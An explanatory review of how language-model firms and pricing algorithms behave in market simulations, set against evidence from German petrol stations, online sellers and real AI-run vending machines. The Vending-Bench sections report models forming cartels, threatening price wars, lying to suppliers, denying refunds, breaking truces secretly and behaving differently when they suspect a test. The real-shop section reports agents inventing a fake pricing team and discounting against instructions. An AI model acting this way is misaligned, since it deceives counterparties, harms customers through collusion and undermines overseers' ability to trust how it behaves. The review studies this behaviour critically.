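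Every seven days, each model can revise its prices, stock targets and budgets. New stock takes 5 to 10 days to arrive and extra capacity takes three to seven weeks, while research projects typically take 45 to 150 days. A firm makes only 72 rounds of decisions, so it sees the results of few research projects before the market closes.

The model begins each week with an empty conversation, a summary of recent results and its own notes. It has access to its rivals' prices but not their accounts, and the firms can't message one another. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its leftover stock, minus the value it started with. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

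### Matched replacement

A score doesn't show what a company did to the others. To measure that, Yan and colleagues ran the market again with one model removed and a simple fixed rule in its seat. The rule keeps the initial prices, orders up to fixed stock levels and spends $175 a day on development, marketing, reliability and customer support. The seed and the other seven models stay the same, but those models are free to make different decisions in the new market. For each model, the comparison gives three figures:

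- private gain = the model's score − the rule's score in the same seat
- effect on rivals = the seven rivals' total score alongside the model − their total score alongside the rule
- market change = private gain + effect on rivals

One market with all eight models and eight markets with a replacement, each run with three seeds, make 27 main runs. These are the averages in thousands of dollars:

| | Average score | Private gain | Effect on rivals | Market change | Bankruptcies in 24 outcomes |
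|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 117 | +116 | +350 | +467 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 98 | +132 | −221 | −90 | 0 |
| **Qwen 3.8 Max** | 8 | +23 | +134 | +157 | 0 |
| **Fixed rule** | −47 | – | – | – | 0 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | −115 | +14 | −98 | −84 | 1 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | −120 | −53 | +109 | +56 | 0 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | −159 | −55 | −518 | −573 | 3 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | −314 | −327 | −131 | −458 | 3 |
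| **Doubao Seed 1.8** | −435 | −460 | −180 | −640 | 9 |

Some sums are off by one because of rounding. Astra and Sol both did much better than the rule would have done in their seats, but Astra's rivals also did better while Sol's did worse. If we looked only at private gain, Sol would rank higher.

Only three of the eight models made money on average, and the rule beat the other five. The eight companies lost money overall with every seed, so Astra's market change of +$467,000 means a smaller combined loss. In an earlier test against eight other fixed-rule firms, the rule earned about $79,000. Against seven language models it lost $47,000, even though fewer firms were sharing the same customers. This suggests the models were much tougher competitors, or at least more destructive ones.

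A firm can hurt its rivals without behaving badly, by cutting prices or improving its products. The score leaves out customers, who gain from both. Sol's −$221,000 may largely reflect ordinary competition.

### How stable the effects are

A market run by language models can turn out differently even with the same seed, because the models' answers vary by chance. Yan and colleagues ran all the markets for one of the three seeds two more times, and this variation was enough to reverse the sign of Astra's total effect on its rivals. Adding up the published effects on individual rivals gives totals of +$366,000, −$168,000 and +$313,000 for the three versions.

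Sol's effect was almost identical in the three versions, at −$333,000, −$347,000 and −$320,000, but it was +$197,000 with the second seed and −$528,000 with the third. So it seems to depend mostly on the economic conditions each seed produces, and three seeds are very few for estimating an average over such conditions.

The results also depend on what replaces the model. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison using a firm that never changes its initial settings. With the first seed, Astra's average effect on its rivals was +$170,000 compared with the rule and −$152,000 compared with this passive firm, so the finding that Astra helps its rivals depends on the comparison with that particular rule. They emphasise that the market change kept its sign for seven of the eight models, but the effect on rivals, which matched replacement was designed to isolate, kept its sign for only five.

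There are 56 ordered pairs of models, and the paper reports comparatively stable effects for four of them. In these pairs, the average effect over five measurements was larger than its standard deviation:

- Astra on DeepSeek Flash (+$170,000)
- Astra on DeepSeek Pro (+$104,000)
- Sol on Sonnet (−$135,000)
- DeepSeek Pro on Doubao (−$91,000)

Even if no model affected any other, a pair would pass this test about 9% of the time, assuming the measurements were independent and normally distributed. Chance alone would therefore produce about five passing pairs out of 56, so finding four is not evidence that any of these effects are real, though some may be.

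### Which behaviours might explain the results

Yan and colleagues offer some hypothetical explanations based on the accounts and notes. Astra repeatedly cut surplus stock and unused capacity. Sol spent more than twice as much on marketing ($82,000 against $36,000), expanded further and cut back when demand weakened. Sol also took about 15,000 more customer orders per run than the rule did, while Astra took about 6,500 more than the rule.

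Compared with their results alongside the rule, the seven rivals together took in $437,000 less and spent $793,000 less alongside Astra. Alongside Sol, they took in $1,066,000 less and spent only $882,000 less. Astra's apparent benefit to its rivals therefore came from their lower spending, since their sales fell. They may have spent less because Astra put less pressure on them, but the design doesn't rule out other causes. A researcher could test this idea by capping Sol's marketing budget and running the markets again.

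The notes show Doubao copying DeepSeek Pro's prices in all three markets where every seat had a language model. In one of these markets, Doubao matched list prices of $72 and $130, then added discounts of $5 and $10. With all three seeds, Sonnet spent more on development and innovation when Sol was in the market.

Some of the worst results look like blunders rather than strategies. In one market, Doubao raised two stock targets to 10,000 units and spent $469,000 on stock in a day. In another, DeepSeek Pro set development and marketing budgets totaling $138,450 a day and went bankrupt within three days, before its next chance to revise them. Sonnet failed to submit a valid decision in 24% of its weeks, usually because it had used up its allowance of replies, words or time. Its old settings then stayed in force, so its low score partly measures how well it worked with the software.

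The fixed closing date also affects strategy. In one run, Astra stopped reordering on day 490 and spent the last ten days selling off its stock. That makes sense when the market closes on day 500, but few real companies know when they will close.

### Price crashes in Agent Bazaar

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a simpler market in which language-model firms often go bankrupt. Five firms running the same model sell one product for 365 days. Each unit costs a firm $1, overheads are $2 a day, and about 30 customers arrive each day. Each customer compares a fixed number of firms and buys from the cheapest.

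When customers compared three firms, 87% of Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67% of GPT 5.4 firms went bankrupt. The survivors charged about three and a half times unit cost. No Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms went bankrupt, and their prices settled at 1.94 times unit cost. Each figure covers only 15 firms in three runs, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Karten and colleagues attribute the crashes to firms undercutting one another until they sell below cost, and contrast this with the high prices that Q-learners reach. However, the markets differ as much as the learners do. In the standard logit game, firms can't go bankrupt, and the lowest price they can choose is usually well above cost.

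The shopping rule alone may also cause many of the bankruptcies. If each customer compares three of the five firms and the order of prices stays the same, the cheapest firm gets 60% of customers, the second cheapest 30% and the third 10%, while the two most expensive firms sell nothing. If customers compare all five, the cheapest firm gets every customer. A firm with no sales doesn't last long, because the model also taxes cash at 5%. If the tax is due every day, as the profit formula implies, a firm that starts with $500 and neither buys nor sells goes bankrupt after 51 days, compared with 250 days without the tax.

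Karten and colleagues instructed some firms, called stabilizing firms, never to price below cost and not to follow rivals' price cuts. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed, even if all five were stabilizing firms. This may be because the cheapest firm took every customer, so the others could fail without any firm selling below cost.

#### What training changed

Karten and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, against fixed copies of the untrained model. At first, all five firms had the stabilizing instructions. As more firms survived, the researchers added markets in which fewer firms had those instructions. The overall survival rate rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Survival also rose among firms without the stabilizing instructions, from 0% to 68%. Karten and colleagues conclude that the trained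 firms provide a price floor that steadies the whole market.

But training episodes lasted only 32 days. With the same starting cash and tax, a firm that did nothing would have about $65 left at the end, so surviving that long is fairly easy. The opponents also never adapted, and Karten and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested the trained model against firms that keep learning.

The paper ranks 20 models by an Economic Alignment Score. The trained model came first with 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. The score combines market stability, resistance to fraud (measured in a separate used-car market), firm survival and profit. It leaves out the price customers pay, so a stable cartel would score well. A price of $2 is twice the unit cost and well above the roughly $1.33 each firm would need to charge to cover its overheads if customers were spread evenly. Training made the firms more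 stable, but it isn't clear that the market became better for anyone except the sellers.

### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. They negotiate with suppliers, handle complaints and, unlike the firms in CEO Arena, can email one another. Any cartel they form is therefore an explicit agreement rather than the tacit collusion studied in most pricing simulations.

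Four rounds from 2026 show how much the results depend on which models take part:

| | Finishing order | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **April** | GPT-5.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| **May** | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ahead of Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices and threatened price wars |
| **June** | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 ahead of Claude Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed price agreements |
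| **July** | GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Opus 5 broke the most truces |

The April account comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relays a post by Sam Altman, who heads the company that makes GPT-5.5.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a typical agreement. Opus 4.8 considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, accepted the proposed agreement anyway and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. In another case, it asked a competitor to restore the agreed prices and warned that its own reserves for a price war were larger. This was an explicit threat of punishment, but price and profit data would be needed to tell whether such threats made cheating unprofitable.

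Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 started every cartel in the five June runs. Opus 4.8 accepted proposals to form cartels, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a rival into a wholesale customer whose prices it could dictate. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it is at most weak evidence that the two models differ.

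Counting agreements between simulated companies can miss coordination that happens without one. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests*, Fable 5 once refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Customers might have paid much the same as if it had joined.

#### Why the truces broke

In the July round, drinks cost the operators $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that when the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. This lowered its margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle, and customers in this market almost always choose the cheapest option.

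The instructions may have made such betrayals more likely. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each model's goal was to make more money than the others, which differs from making as much as possible. Suppose the two bakeries cared only about being ahead. If both keep to €4, they tie. If one cuts to €3, it earns €180 that day while the other earns €30, a lead of €150. Even if the other then charges €3 forever, both earn the same from then on, so the first keeps its lead. The threat of retaliation, which deters a patient firm that wants profit, therefore doesn't deter one that only wants to be ahead.

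Models still behaved differently under the same instructions. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts would mean more as a share of the truces each model made, since a model that makes fewer truces has fewer to break. TechFeed adds that after Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3, it didn't tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it.

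Misconduct was not obviously profitable. Across six July runs, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, yet Sol won. The models also differ in ordinary business skill, so this result doesn't show that honesty increases profits. Opus 4.8, for instance, sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine nearly empty.

#### Solo balances and Arena balances

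Press reports often confuse the Arena with Vending-Bench 2, in which a single model runs a machine with no competitors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the solo score is the average final balance over five runs, and that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Opus 5 set its record of $11,182 in this solo test. TechRepublic reports that it lost to Sol in the July Arena.

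Opus 5 earned its record $11,182 in a test without rivals, and it lost the competitive test in which it broke the truces. TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) nevertheless present the $11,182 as the result of competition. A reader who combined that figure with the broken truces would wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had set the record by cheating rivals.

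### Profit-only instructions and models that know it is a simulation

Andon Labs' instructions tell the models to make money and little else. Manthorpe (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the solo test's instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". In the July Arena, models could report misconduct to a management address, but every message received the same automatic reply and no action followed. These runs therefore show how the models behave under pressure to earn and without enforcement. They provide little evidence of how often the same behaviour would occur in a company with a legal department.

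A single sentence in the instructions might change the agents' behaviour a lot. TechRepublic cites another test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. Researchers could test price agreements directly by running the same vending market with and without a ban on them, and with and without fines.

The models may also recognize that nobody is paying real money. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". CEO Arena's instructions reveal the simulation to the models by referring to simulated days and weeks.

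This knowledge can make a model more willing to collude, because no real customer gets hurt, or less willing, because it suspects a test. Opus 4.8 turned down one price agreement as "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs found that its refusals to act unethically seemed to stem more from the possible consequences than from principle. So we can't assume that models would behave better outside the simulation and adjust the results accordingly.

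TechFeed notes that, five days before Andon Labs published its July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. But Anthropic used its own auditing environments, and a model could easily be honest in those and dishonest in a contest for money.

TechFeed reports how Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, answers the objection that the simulation is only a game. He argues that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. Companies also sell the same models for real commercial work, and *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the vending machine experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

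The reply is a strong answer to anyone who dismisses the results altogether. A shop that installs one of these models gets the same network that generated the cartel proposals, and its owner may well write instructions that mention only profit. But 9 cartels in 12 simulated runs don't predict how often cartels would form among real shops, where rivals may not answer emails and price-fixing can lead to prosecution. A simulated run without misconduct isn't much reassurance either, because a model that behaves well when it predicts that the simulation will punish misconduct may behave worse in a shop where nobody is checking.

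## Comparing the simulation with real firms

A simulated cartel is evidence about real shops only if the simulation resembles them in the ways that matter. Researchers can check this with four kinds of comparison, each harder to pass than the one before:

| Comparison | What the researcher does | Example with petrol stations |
|---|---|---|
| **Matching known patterns** | Checks that the simulation reproduces facts already known | Prices are lower where there are more stations |
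| **Calibrating to data** | Adjusts the model until its figures match real ones | Simulated margins equal the real average of 8 cents a litre |
| **Predicting held-back data** | Fixes the model, then compares it with data that played no part in building it | A model fitted to 2016 predicts margins in 2018 |
| **Predicting the effect of a change** | Fixes the model, predicts what a change will do, then compares that with what happened | The model predicts how far margins rise when stations install new software |

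The last comparison is harder than predicting held-back data because ordinary months resemble one another. A model that assumes next month's price will equal this month's may predict held-back data quite well and still be useless for predicting the effects of a merger.

### Why many models match the same patterns

In the standard logit market, prices fall as firms are added, whether the firms compete or collude. Competing firms charge 1.47 when there are two and 1.33 when there are four, a fall of 0.14. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues had profit indices of 0.85 with two firms and 0.56 with four. If all firms charge the same, these correspond to prices of about 1.77 and 1.63, which is also a fall of 0.14.

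Price levels also can't show whether firms are colluding if the researcher doesn't know their costs. Raising both the unit cost and the quality of the products by 0.30 raises the competitive prices by exactly 0.30, to 1.77 and 1.63. A competitive market with higher costs and quality would therefore have the same prices as the collusive one. To tell them apart, a researcher needs cost data or a disturbance, such as a forced price cut.

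*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) shows how this ambiguity arises among learning firms. Four simulated power generators learned what to bid in 18 versions of a market. The study uses a small seven-node test network and stylised demand and cost figures, so it makes no comparison with a real electricity market.

In three versions where prices stayed above the competitive level, the researchers forced one generator to bid for short-term profit. In the two with low demand, rivals temporarily lowered their bids, which hurt the deviating generator, and then gradually raised them again. In the version with medium demand, rivals had no comparable response, and the deviating generator kept its gain. The high prices in that version probably came from the limited capacity of the power lines, which can leave some customers dependent on a nearby generator.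 Even in the low-demand versions, taking away the agents' memory and patience ended the punishment but didn't consistently lower their bids. Matching any of these simulations to real prices would not show how much of the price came from retaliation and how much from the grid.

### Calibrated fits and held-back data

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used *SOCIOVERSE2*, a platform for simulating societies, to simulate 600 car buyers in Germany. They blended official registration figures into the simulated market shares of 13 brand groups, then compared the adjusted shares with those figures over 41 months. The blending partly explains why the average error was only 0.44 percentage points. They call the result a calibrated backtest and treat forecasting as a separate question.

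Another of their studies does use held-back data. Three hundred simulated manufacturers answered the monthly survey behind the US purchasing managers' index, which measures whether manufacturing is growing. The language model that wrote their answers had a knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and the test covered the next 32 months, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

The simulation's average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming no change. It predicted the direction of change correctly 58.6% of the time, compared with 51.7% for a proxy for market forecasts. Those percentages match 17 and 15 correct predictions out of 29, and coin tosses would get at least 17 right nearly one time in four. The design is sound, but the result is too close to chance to show that the simulated firms improve the predictions. These firms also only answer a survey and don't compete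 with one another.

#### Drug auctions in China

China's national drug procurement auctions let researchers compare simulated competing firms with real ones. For each drug, the government sets a price ceiling and a number of winners, firms submit sealed bids, and the lowest bidders win guaranteed sales. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the auctions for 325 drugs from seven real rounds and let simulated firms learn to bid for profit. The simulated winners matched the real ones 75% of the time when the firms used reinforcement learning, 66% when they used a language model and 64% when they followed hand-written rules.

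The simulation's choice of winners is in a sense a prediction, because the agents learned from profit and not from the list of real winners. But the simulation is given the number of winning firms, which makes the prediction easier. For most drugs, between 50% and 80% of bidders won. If 65% of bidders win, picking that many names at random identifies about 65% of the winners. The language model and the hand-written rules may therefore have done little better than chance, and reinforcement learning perhaps ten points better than chance.

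The simulated prices from all four bidding methods accounted for 76% to 79% of the variation in prices on a logarithmic scale, including those from the hand-written rules, which reached 76% without any learning. Much of this fit probably comes from the difference between cheap and expensive drugs, because each bid has to lie between the firm's cost and the known ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues extended this simulation by letting the government and the hospitals learn as well. Agreement with the real winners, measured by a score that penalises both missed and wrongly chosen winners, rose by just 0.006, to 0.790. They also report that median social welfare was 27% higher and median company profit 34% higher than in the version where only firms learn.

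Those gains are differences between two simulations, and there is no real outcome to compare them with. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such "what if" results are hard to validate "because the counterfactual did not happen". A researcher could partly test them by finding a rule that changed between two real rounds, calibrating the model on the earlier round alone, and predicting the bids and winners in the later one.

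### Petrol stations that installed pricing software

In 2017, AI pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in Germany, which is the kind of real change the strongest comparison needs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) tracks every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018, using a public database to which stations must report every price change.

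There is no public list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the stations' behaviour. For each station, they looked for the week with the sharpest break in each of three measures: how often it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks came within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

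Stations that adopted the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that headquarters may subsidise software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9%.

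The main result concerns postcodes with exactly two stations:

| | Change in average margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| **One station adopted** | −0.8 cents | 0.8 |
| **Both stations adopted** | +3.2 cents | 1.2 |

When both stations in a market adopted the software, margins rose by 38% of the usual 8.4 cents, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 66%. The increase began about a year after both had the software. By then, each station was also more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival's cut, but no more likely to respond to a rival's price rise.

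#### Other explanations for the higher margins

If the software only predicted demand or tracked wholesale prices better, it should also help stations without local rivals. Those stations gained 0.3 cents, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while stations with rivals gained 0.9. But the difference of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.5, so it is only weak evidence against this explanation. The contrast between one adopter and two is more convincing. The delay also counts against the explanation that the programs fail to compete, since their margins should then have been high from the start and fallen as they learned.

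The estimates depend heavily on the method for predicting which stations adopted the software. A direct comparison, which doesn't correct for differences between adopters and other stations, finds a negligible effect on margins. If some brands changed their whole pricing policy when they adopted the software, the software's estimated effect would also include the effect of the policy change.

The evidence on price cuts is also partly circular, because Assad and colleagues identified adopters partly by their faster reactions to rivals. But this circularity can't easily explain why only the response to cuts changed. They also found similar margin results when they identified adopters without using reaction times.

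Successive versions of the study used different methods and all found that margins rose, but the size of the increase remains uncertain. In Assad's earlier working paper, the increase was 28% for two adopting stations. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a later version that uses four signs of adoption, including reactions to oil prices and local weather. It classifies only about 20% of stations as adopters, and finds that margins rose by about 15% overall and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all had adopted. The version that Assad and colleagues (2024) published keeps the main conclusion that margins in these small markets rise only if every station adopts.

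The German result agrees in direction with the simulations, but comparing the sizes of the effects would mean little. In the standard logit market, moving from the Nash price to the Q-learners' price of 1.77 raises the margin by 63%. Although this increase is within the German range, the logit values were not chosen to resemble petrol stations.

### Online sellers and faster pricing

By contrast, pricing software initially lowered prices in online retail. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff compared prices before and after sellers began using automatic repricing tools. Sellers that adopted a tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%.

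The companies that sell these tools then added "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Musolff finds these strategies effective, and in a model of the market, prices fall at first but eventually rise well above their starting level. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether pricing software helps customers, depending on whether they looked only at the first months or only at the end.

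The IBM group's simulated sellers had undercut one another in similar cycles two decades earlier. The tool companies designed the resets in the real cycles, so the resemblance doesn't show that real programs learned anything. Musolff's result is evidence about rules people wrote to soften competition. It matters for simulations with learning agents mainly because it shows that much simpler programs can also produce rising prices and price cycles.

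Prices can also rise without punishment or coordination if one firm reprices faster than the other. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior pricing algorithm can start the increase. Brown and MacKay modeled this with firms that choose pricing algorithms instead of prices, and also documented algorithmic pricing by online sellers of medicines.

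We can work out a simple version in the standard logit market. Suppose one firm sets its price once a week and the other can respond immediately. The slow firm knows that the fast one will always choose its most profitable reply, so it has an incentive to raise its price and draw the fast firm part of the way up:

| | Price | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| **Each firm at the Nash price** | 1.47 | 0.223 |
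| **Slow firm** | 1.64 | 0.237 |
| **Fast firm** | 1.55 | 0.295 |

Both firms earn more and customers pay more, although neither firm ever threatens the other. The average margin rises by about 25%.

The German data provide a rough check. If differences in repricing speed explained the higher margins at petrol stations, margins should have risen where only one of two stations had the software. The estimated change there was slightly negative, and its 95% range excludes an increase of more than about 9%. Assad and colleagues also found no significant change at the non-adopting station. Differences in speed therefore seem a poor explanation for petrol margins, though they may matter more in markets where some sellers reprice hourly and others weekly.

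### Which algorithm the firms used

None of this field evidence shows which learning method, if any, produced the higher prices. Assad and colleagues say they can't be sure what type of algorithm the stations used or whether owners handed all pricing decisions to it. Suppliers advertise machine learning but publish little about how their programs work, as Clark and Ershov note.

The comparison also depends on whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. If they did, the supplier might have coordinated their prices by pooling their data, without either station's program having to learn to respond to an independent rival. If they bought different programs, the result is closer to the simulations of separate learners. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities carry out a census of petrol-pricing software to find out. Until someone does, the German study supports the claim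 that pricing software can raise competing firms' margins, but not the claim that Q-learning or any other particular method did so.

### The timing problem

The algorithms in the best-known simulations learn far too slowly to explain what happened in Germany. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the share of choices made at random after t periods is e^(−0.000004t), which halves about every 173,000 periods (ln 2/0.000004). That is about 475 years for a firm that sets one price a day and 20 years for a firm that reprices every hour.

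Margins at the German stations began to rise after about a year, or roughly 8,800 hourly periods. On the simulated schedule, about 97% of prices would still be random by then. Shorter periods don't solve the problem, because each price has to stay in place long enough for customers to react.

Shorter periods also change the meaning of the discount factor. At the usual δ of 0.95 per period, a firm that reprices hourly would value a euro earned a day later at 29 cents, and one earned a week later at almost nothing. A realistic hourly δ would be very close to 1, but then the estimated values in a Q-learning table become so large that they cause numerical problems. Frick avoids this with an algorithm that maximises average profit, without a discount factor.

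The pairs that learned to collude took about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices are set hourly. PPO's 5,000 periods would take only seven months, but PPO charges high prices whatever its rival does, whereas the stations became more likely to match price cuts.

#### Training before deployment

The usual reply is that a firm can train its software offline, before it sets any real prices. Clark and Ershov report that suppliers start by training on historical data. This answers part of the objection, because petrol stations then don't have to charge random prices for years.

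Old records only show how a rival reacted before it adopted its new software. A supplier could instead train its pricing program against a copy of the same program in a simulator. The rematching tests suggest that its prices would then fall when it faced a program it hadn't trained against. Even if prices mostly recovered in a tenth of the original training time, as they did for rematched Q-learners, that could still take about eleven years if the program set prices hourly.

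If both stations install the same pre-trained program, however, each faces a rival much like the one it trained against, and prices could rise almost immediately. The one-year delay in Germany doesn't fit that explanation well, unless the programs still had to adapt to local conditions. A survey of which stations share a supplier would therefore also help explain the delay.

People may have done some of the learning. Frick points out that human managers took about as long, a couple of years, to learn to coordinate petrol prices in Byrne and de Roos's study. The delay could partly reflect managers learning to use the new software, and we can't rule this out from the price data alone.

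### Language models and human players

When simulated firms stand in for human managers, they should be compared with people facing the same decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 340 records of human play in a game about two companies racing to develop AI.

In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe. Unsafe moves a company forward by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and pays more immediately. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, but the larger its share of Unsafe choices, the more likely it is to lose everything it has earned.

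In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time. The other models ranged from 17% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano would be an excellent substitute for people if judged by this average.

The models' choices differed from people's in their order. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among the human players. GPT-5-nano's sequences fell almost entirely into three of these patterns, and Claude Opus 5's into two. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the eleven. People's choices depended mainly on what the opponent had just done, while GPT-5.4-nano's had no single strong predictor. This difference matters a lot in a simulated market, because whether a price cut is profitable depends on how the rival responds.

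The diversity comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human records come from hundreds of different people, while 60 records from one model are more like 60 attempts by the same person. Mixing several models would give more variety, though not necessarily in the same proportions as among people.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven models, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore produce plausible moves without keeping track of the competition. The same test would be useful in a market simulation before anyone interprets a model's prices as a strategy.

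### Real shops run by language models

Andon Labs, which runs the simulated Vending-Bench Arena, has also put language models in charge of real vending machines. Project Vend, its experiment with Anthropic, began with a machine in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The models chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and took special orders from customers over Slack. Sales totaled more than $14,000, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

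Models have shown poor business judgement in both simulated and real businesses. In simulations, they have sent money to fraudulent wholesalers and let their machines run nearly empty. In a real business, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1 and agreed to sell a customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The credit's face value was more than three times the total sales of all seven machines. The agent cancelled the happy-hour orders after someone questioned whether the business could afford them.

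The models also made things up in both settings, but apparently for different reasons. In the Arena, one model invented a competitor's quote to get a lower price from a supplier. At the real machines, the inventions mostly served to please or reassure customers. When an Andon Labs staff member asked who made sure prices were fair, an agent named the four members of a pricing team that did not exist.

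The Arena's hard bargaining and price-fixing did not appear at the real machines, where agents were more likely to give discounts against instructions than to overcharge. Factors other than real money could explain this difference. The report doesn't describe competing machines at the same site, so the real machines' agents may have had nobody to fix prices with. Those agents also ran on 2025 models, while the Arena rounds with cartels used 2026 models.

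The customers also differed. Simulated customers mostly buy the cheapest drink, while real ones haggled with the agents and flattered them. On most days, people at every site tried more than once to trick the agents. Staff at AI companies are probably unusually keen to do this, so the real machines' losses may be larger than an ordinary shop's would be. Human help has the opposite effect, because reviewers stopped at least one misguided email, and reminders about profit from staff or friendly customers got agents to pursue it again.

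Agents' language can also escalate when they run a business for months. At one site, Andon Labs put two agents in charge of daily operations and a third above them as chief executive. The operating agents never tried to overrule the chief executive, but when staff were slow to process some refunds, it described the delay as a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs says this tends to happen as models read their own and one another's messages. A short pricing simulation that gives each model only a table of recent prices would not show this.

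To find out how well the Arena predicts real conduct, researchers would have to run the same model versions in the simulation and on real machines, with the same instructions and products, and put the competing machines in the same building. Before the real machines opened, they could record how the models ranked in the simulation and how each responded to a price cut. They could then cut the price at one real machine for a week and see whether its rivals responded as they had in the simulation.

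## Using the results in a decision

Authorities and companies often have to decide before anyone has compared a simulation with the real market. Four steps help to show how much a decision should depend on the simulation:

1. State the decision, including what will happen if nobody acts.
2. State whether it rests on a claim about what is possible, a comparison or a forecast.
3. Find the assumption whose failure would reverse the decision.
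4. Compare the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of waiting.

Part of the decision is arithmetic. Suppose an authority is considering a rule on petrol-pricing software. The rule would cost €2 million a year whether or not the software raises prices, and would save drivers €10 million a year if it does. The expected savings exceed the cost if the probability that the software raises prices is above 20%. If the authority puts that probability at 30%, the rule's expected net benefit over ten years is 10 × (0.3 × 10 − 2) = €10 million.

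But suppose a one-year survey would settle the question. Waiting for the survey and adopting the rule only if it finds a problem is worth 9 × 0.3 × (10 − 2) = €21.6 million, before the cost of the survey. Adopting the rule now and repealing it if the survey finds no problem is worth slightly more, €22.6 million. Waiting is better if repeal is difficult, or if the rule would destroy the evidence by making stations switch off the software.

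### Does pricing software need rules?

The best-known simulations show that independent programs can reach high prices in a simple market. That is enough to justify asking suppliers how their programs work, or requiring firms to keep records of how they set prices. Banning the software would require evidence that prices would be lower without it. The simulations also assume that competing firms run separate programs, and this is the assumption most likely to reverse the decision if it is wrong. If the firms share a supplier, the authority should examine that supplier's data and design, and simulations of independent learners are of little use.

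Official bodies have been cautious about the simulations. According to Dorner, the German and French competition authorities questioned in a 2019 report whether such results are strong evidence about real markets. The OECD (2017) and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2018) released their papers on algorithms and collusion before Calvano and colleagues published their experiment in 2020. Dorner cites the OECD for a definition of collusion that includes monitoring and punishment, and the UK authority for a tenfold rise in how often Amazon changed its prices. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Commissioner for competition, reportedly called automated systems reaching a meeting of minds "still science fiction" but wanted the Commission to be ready for it.

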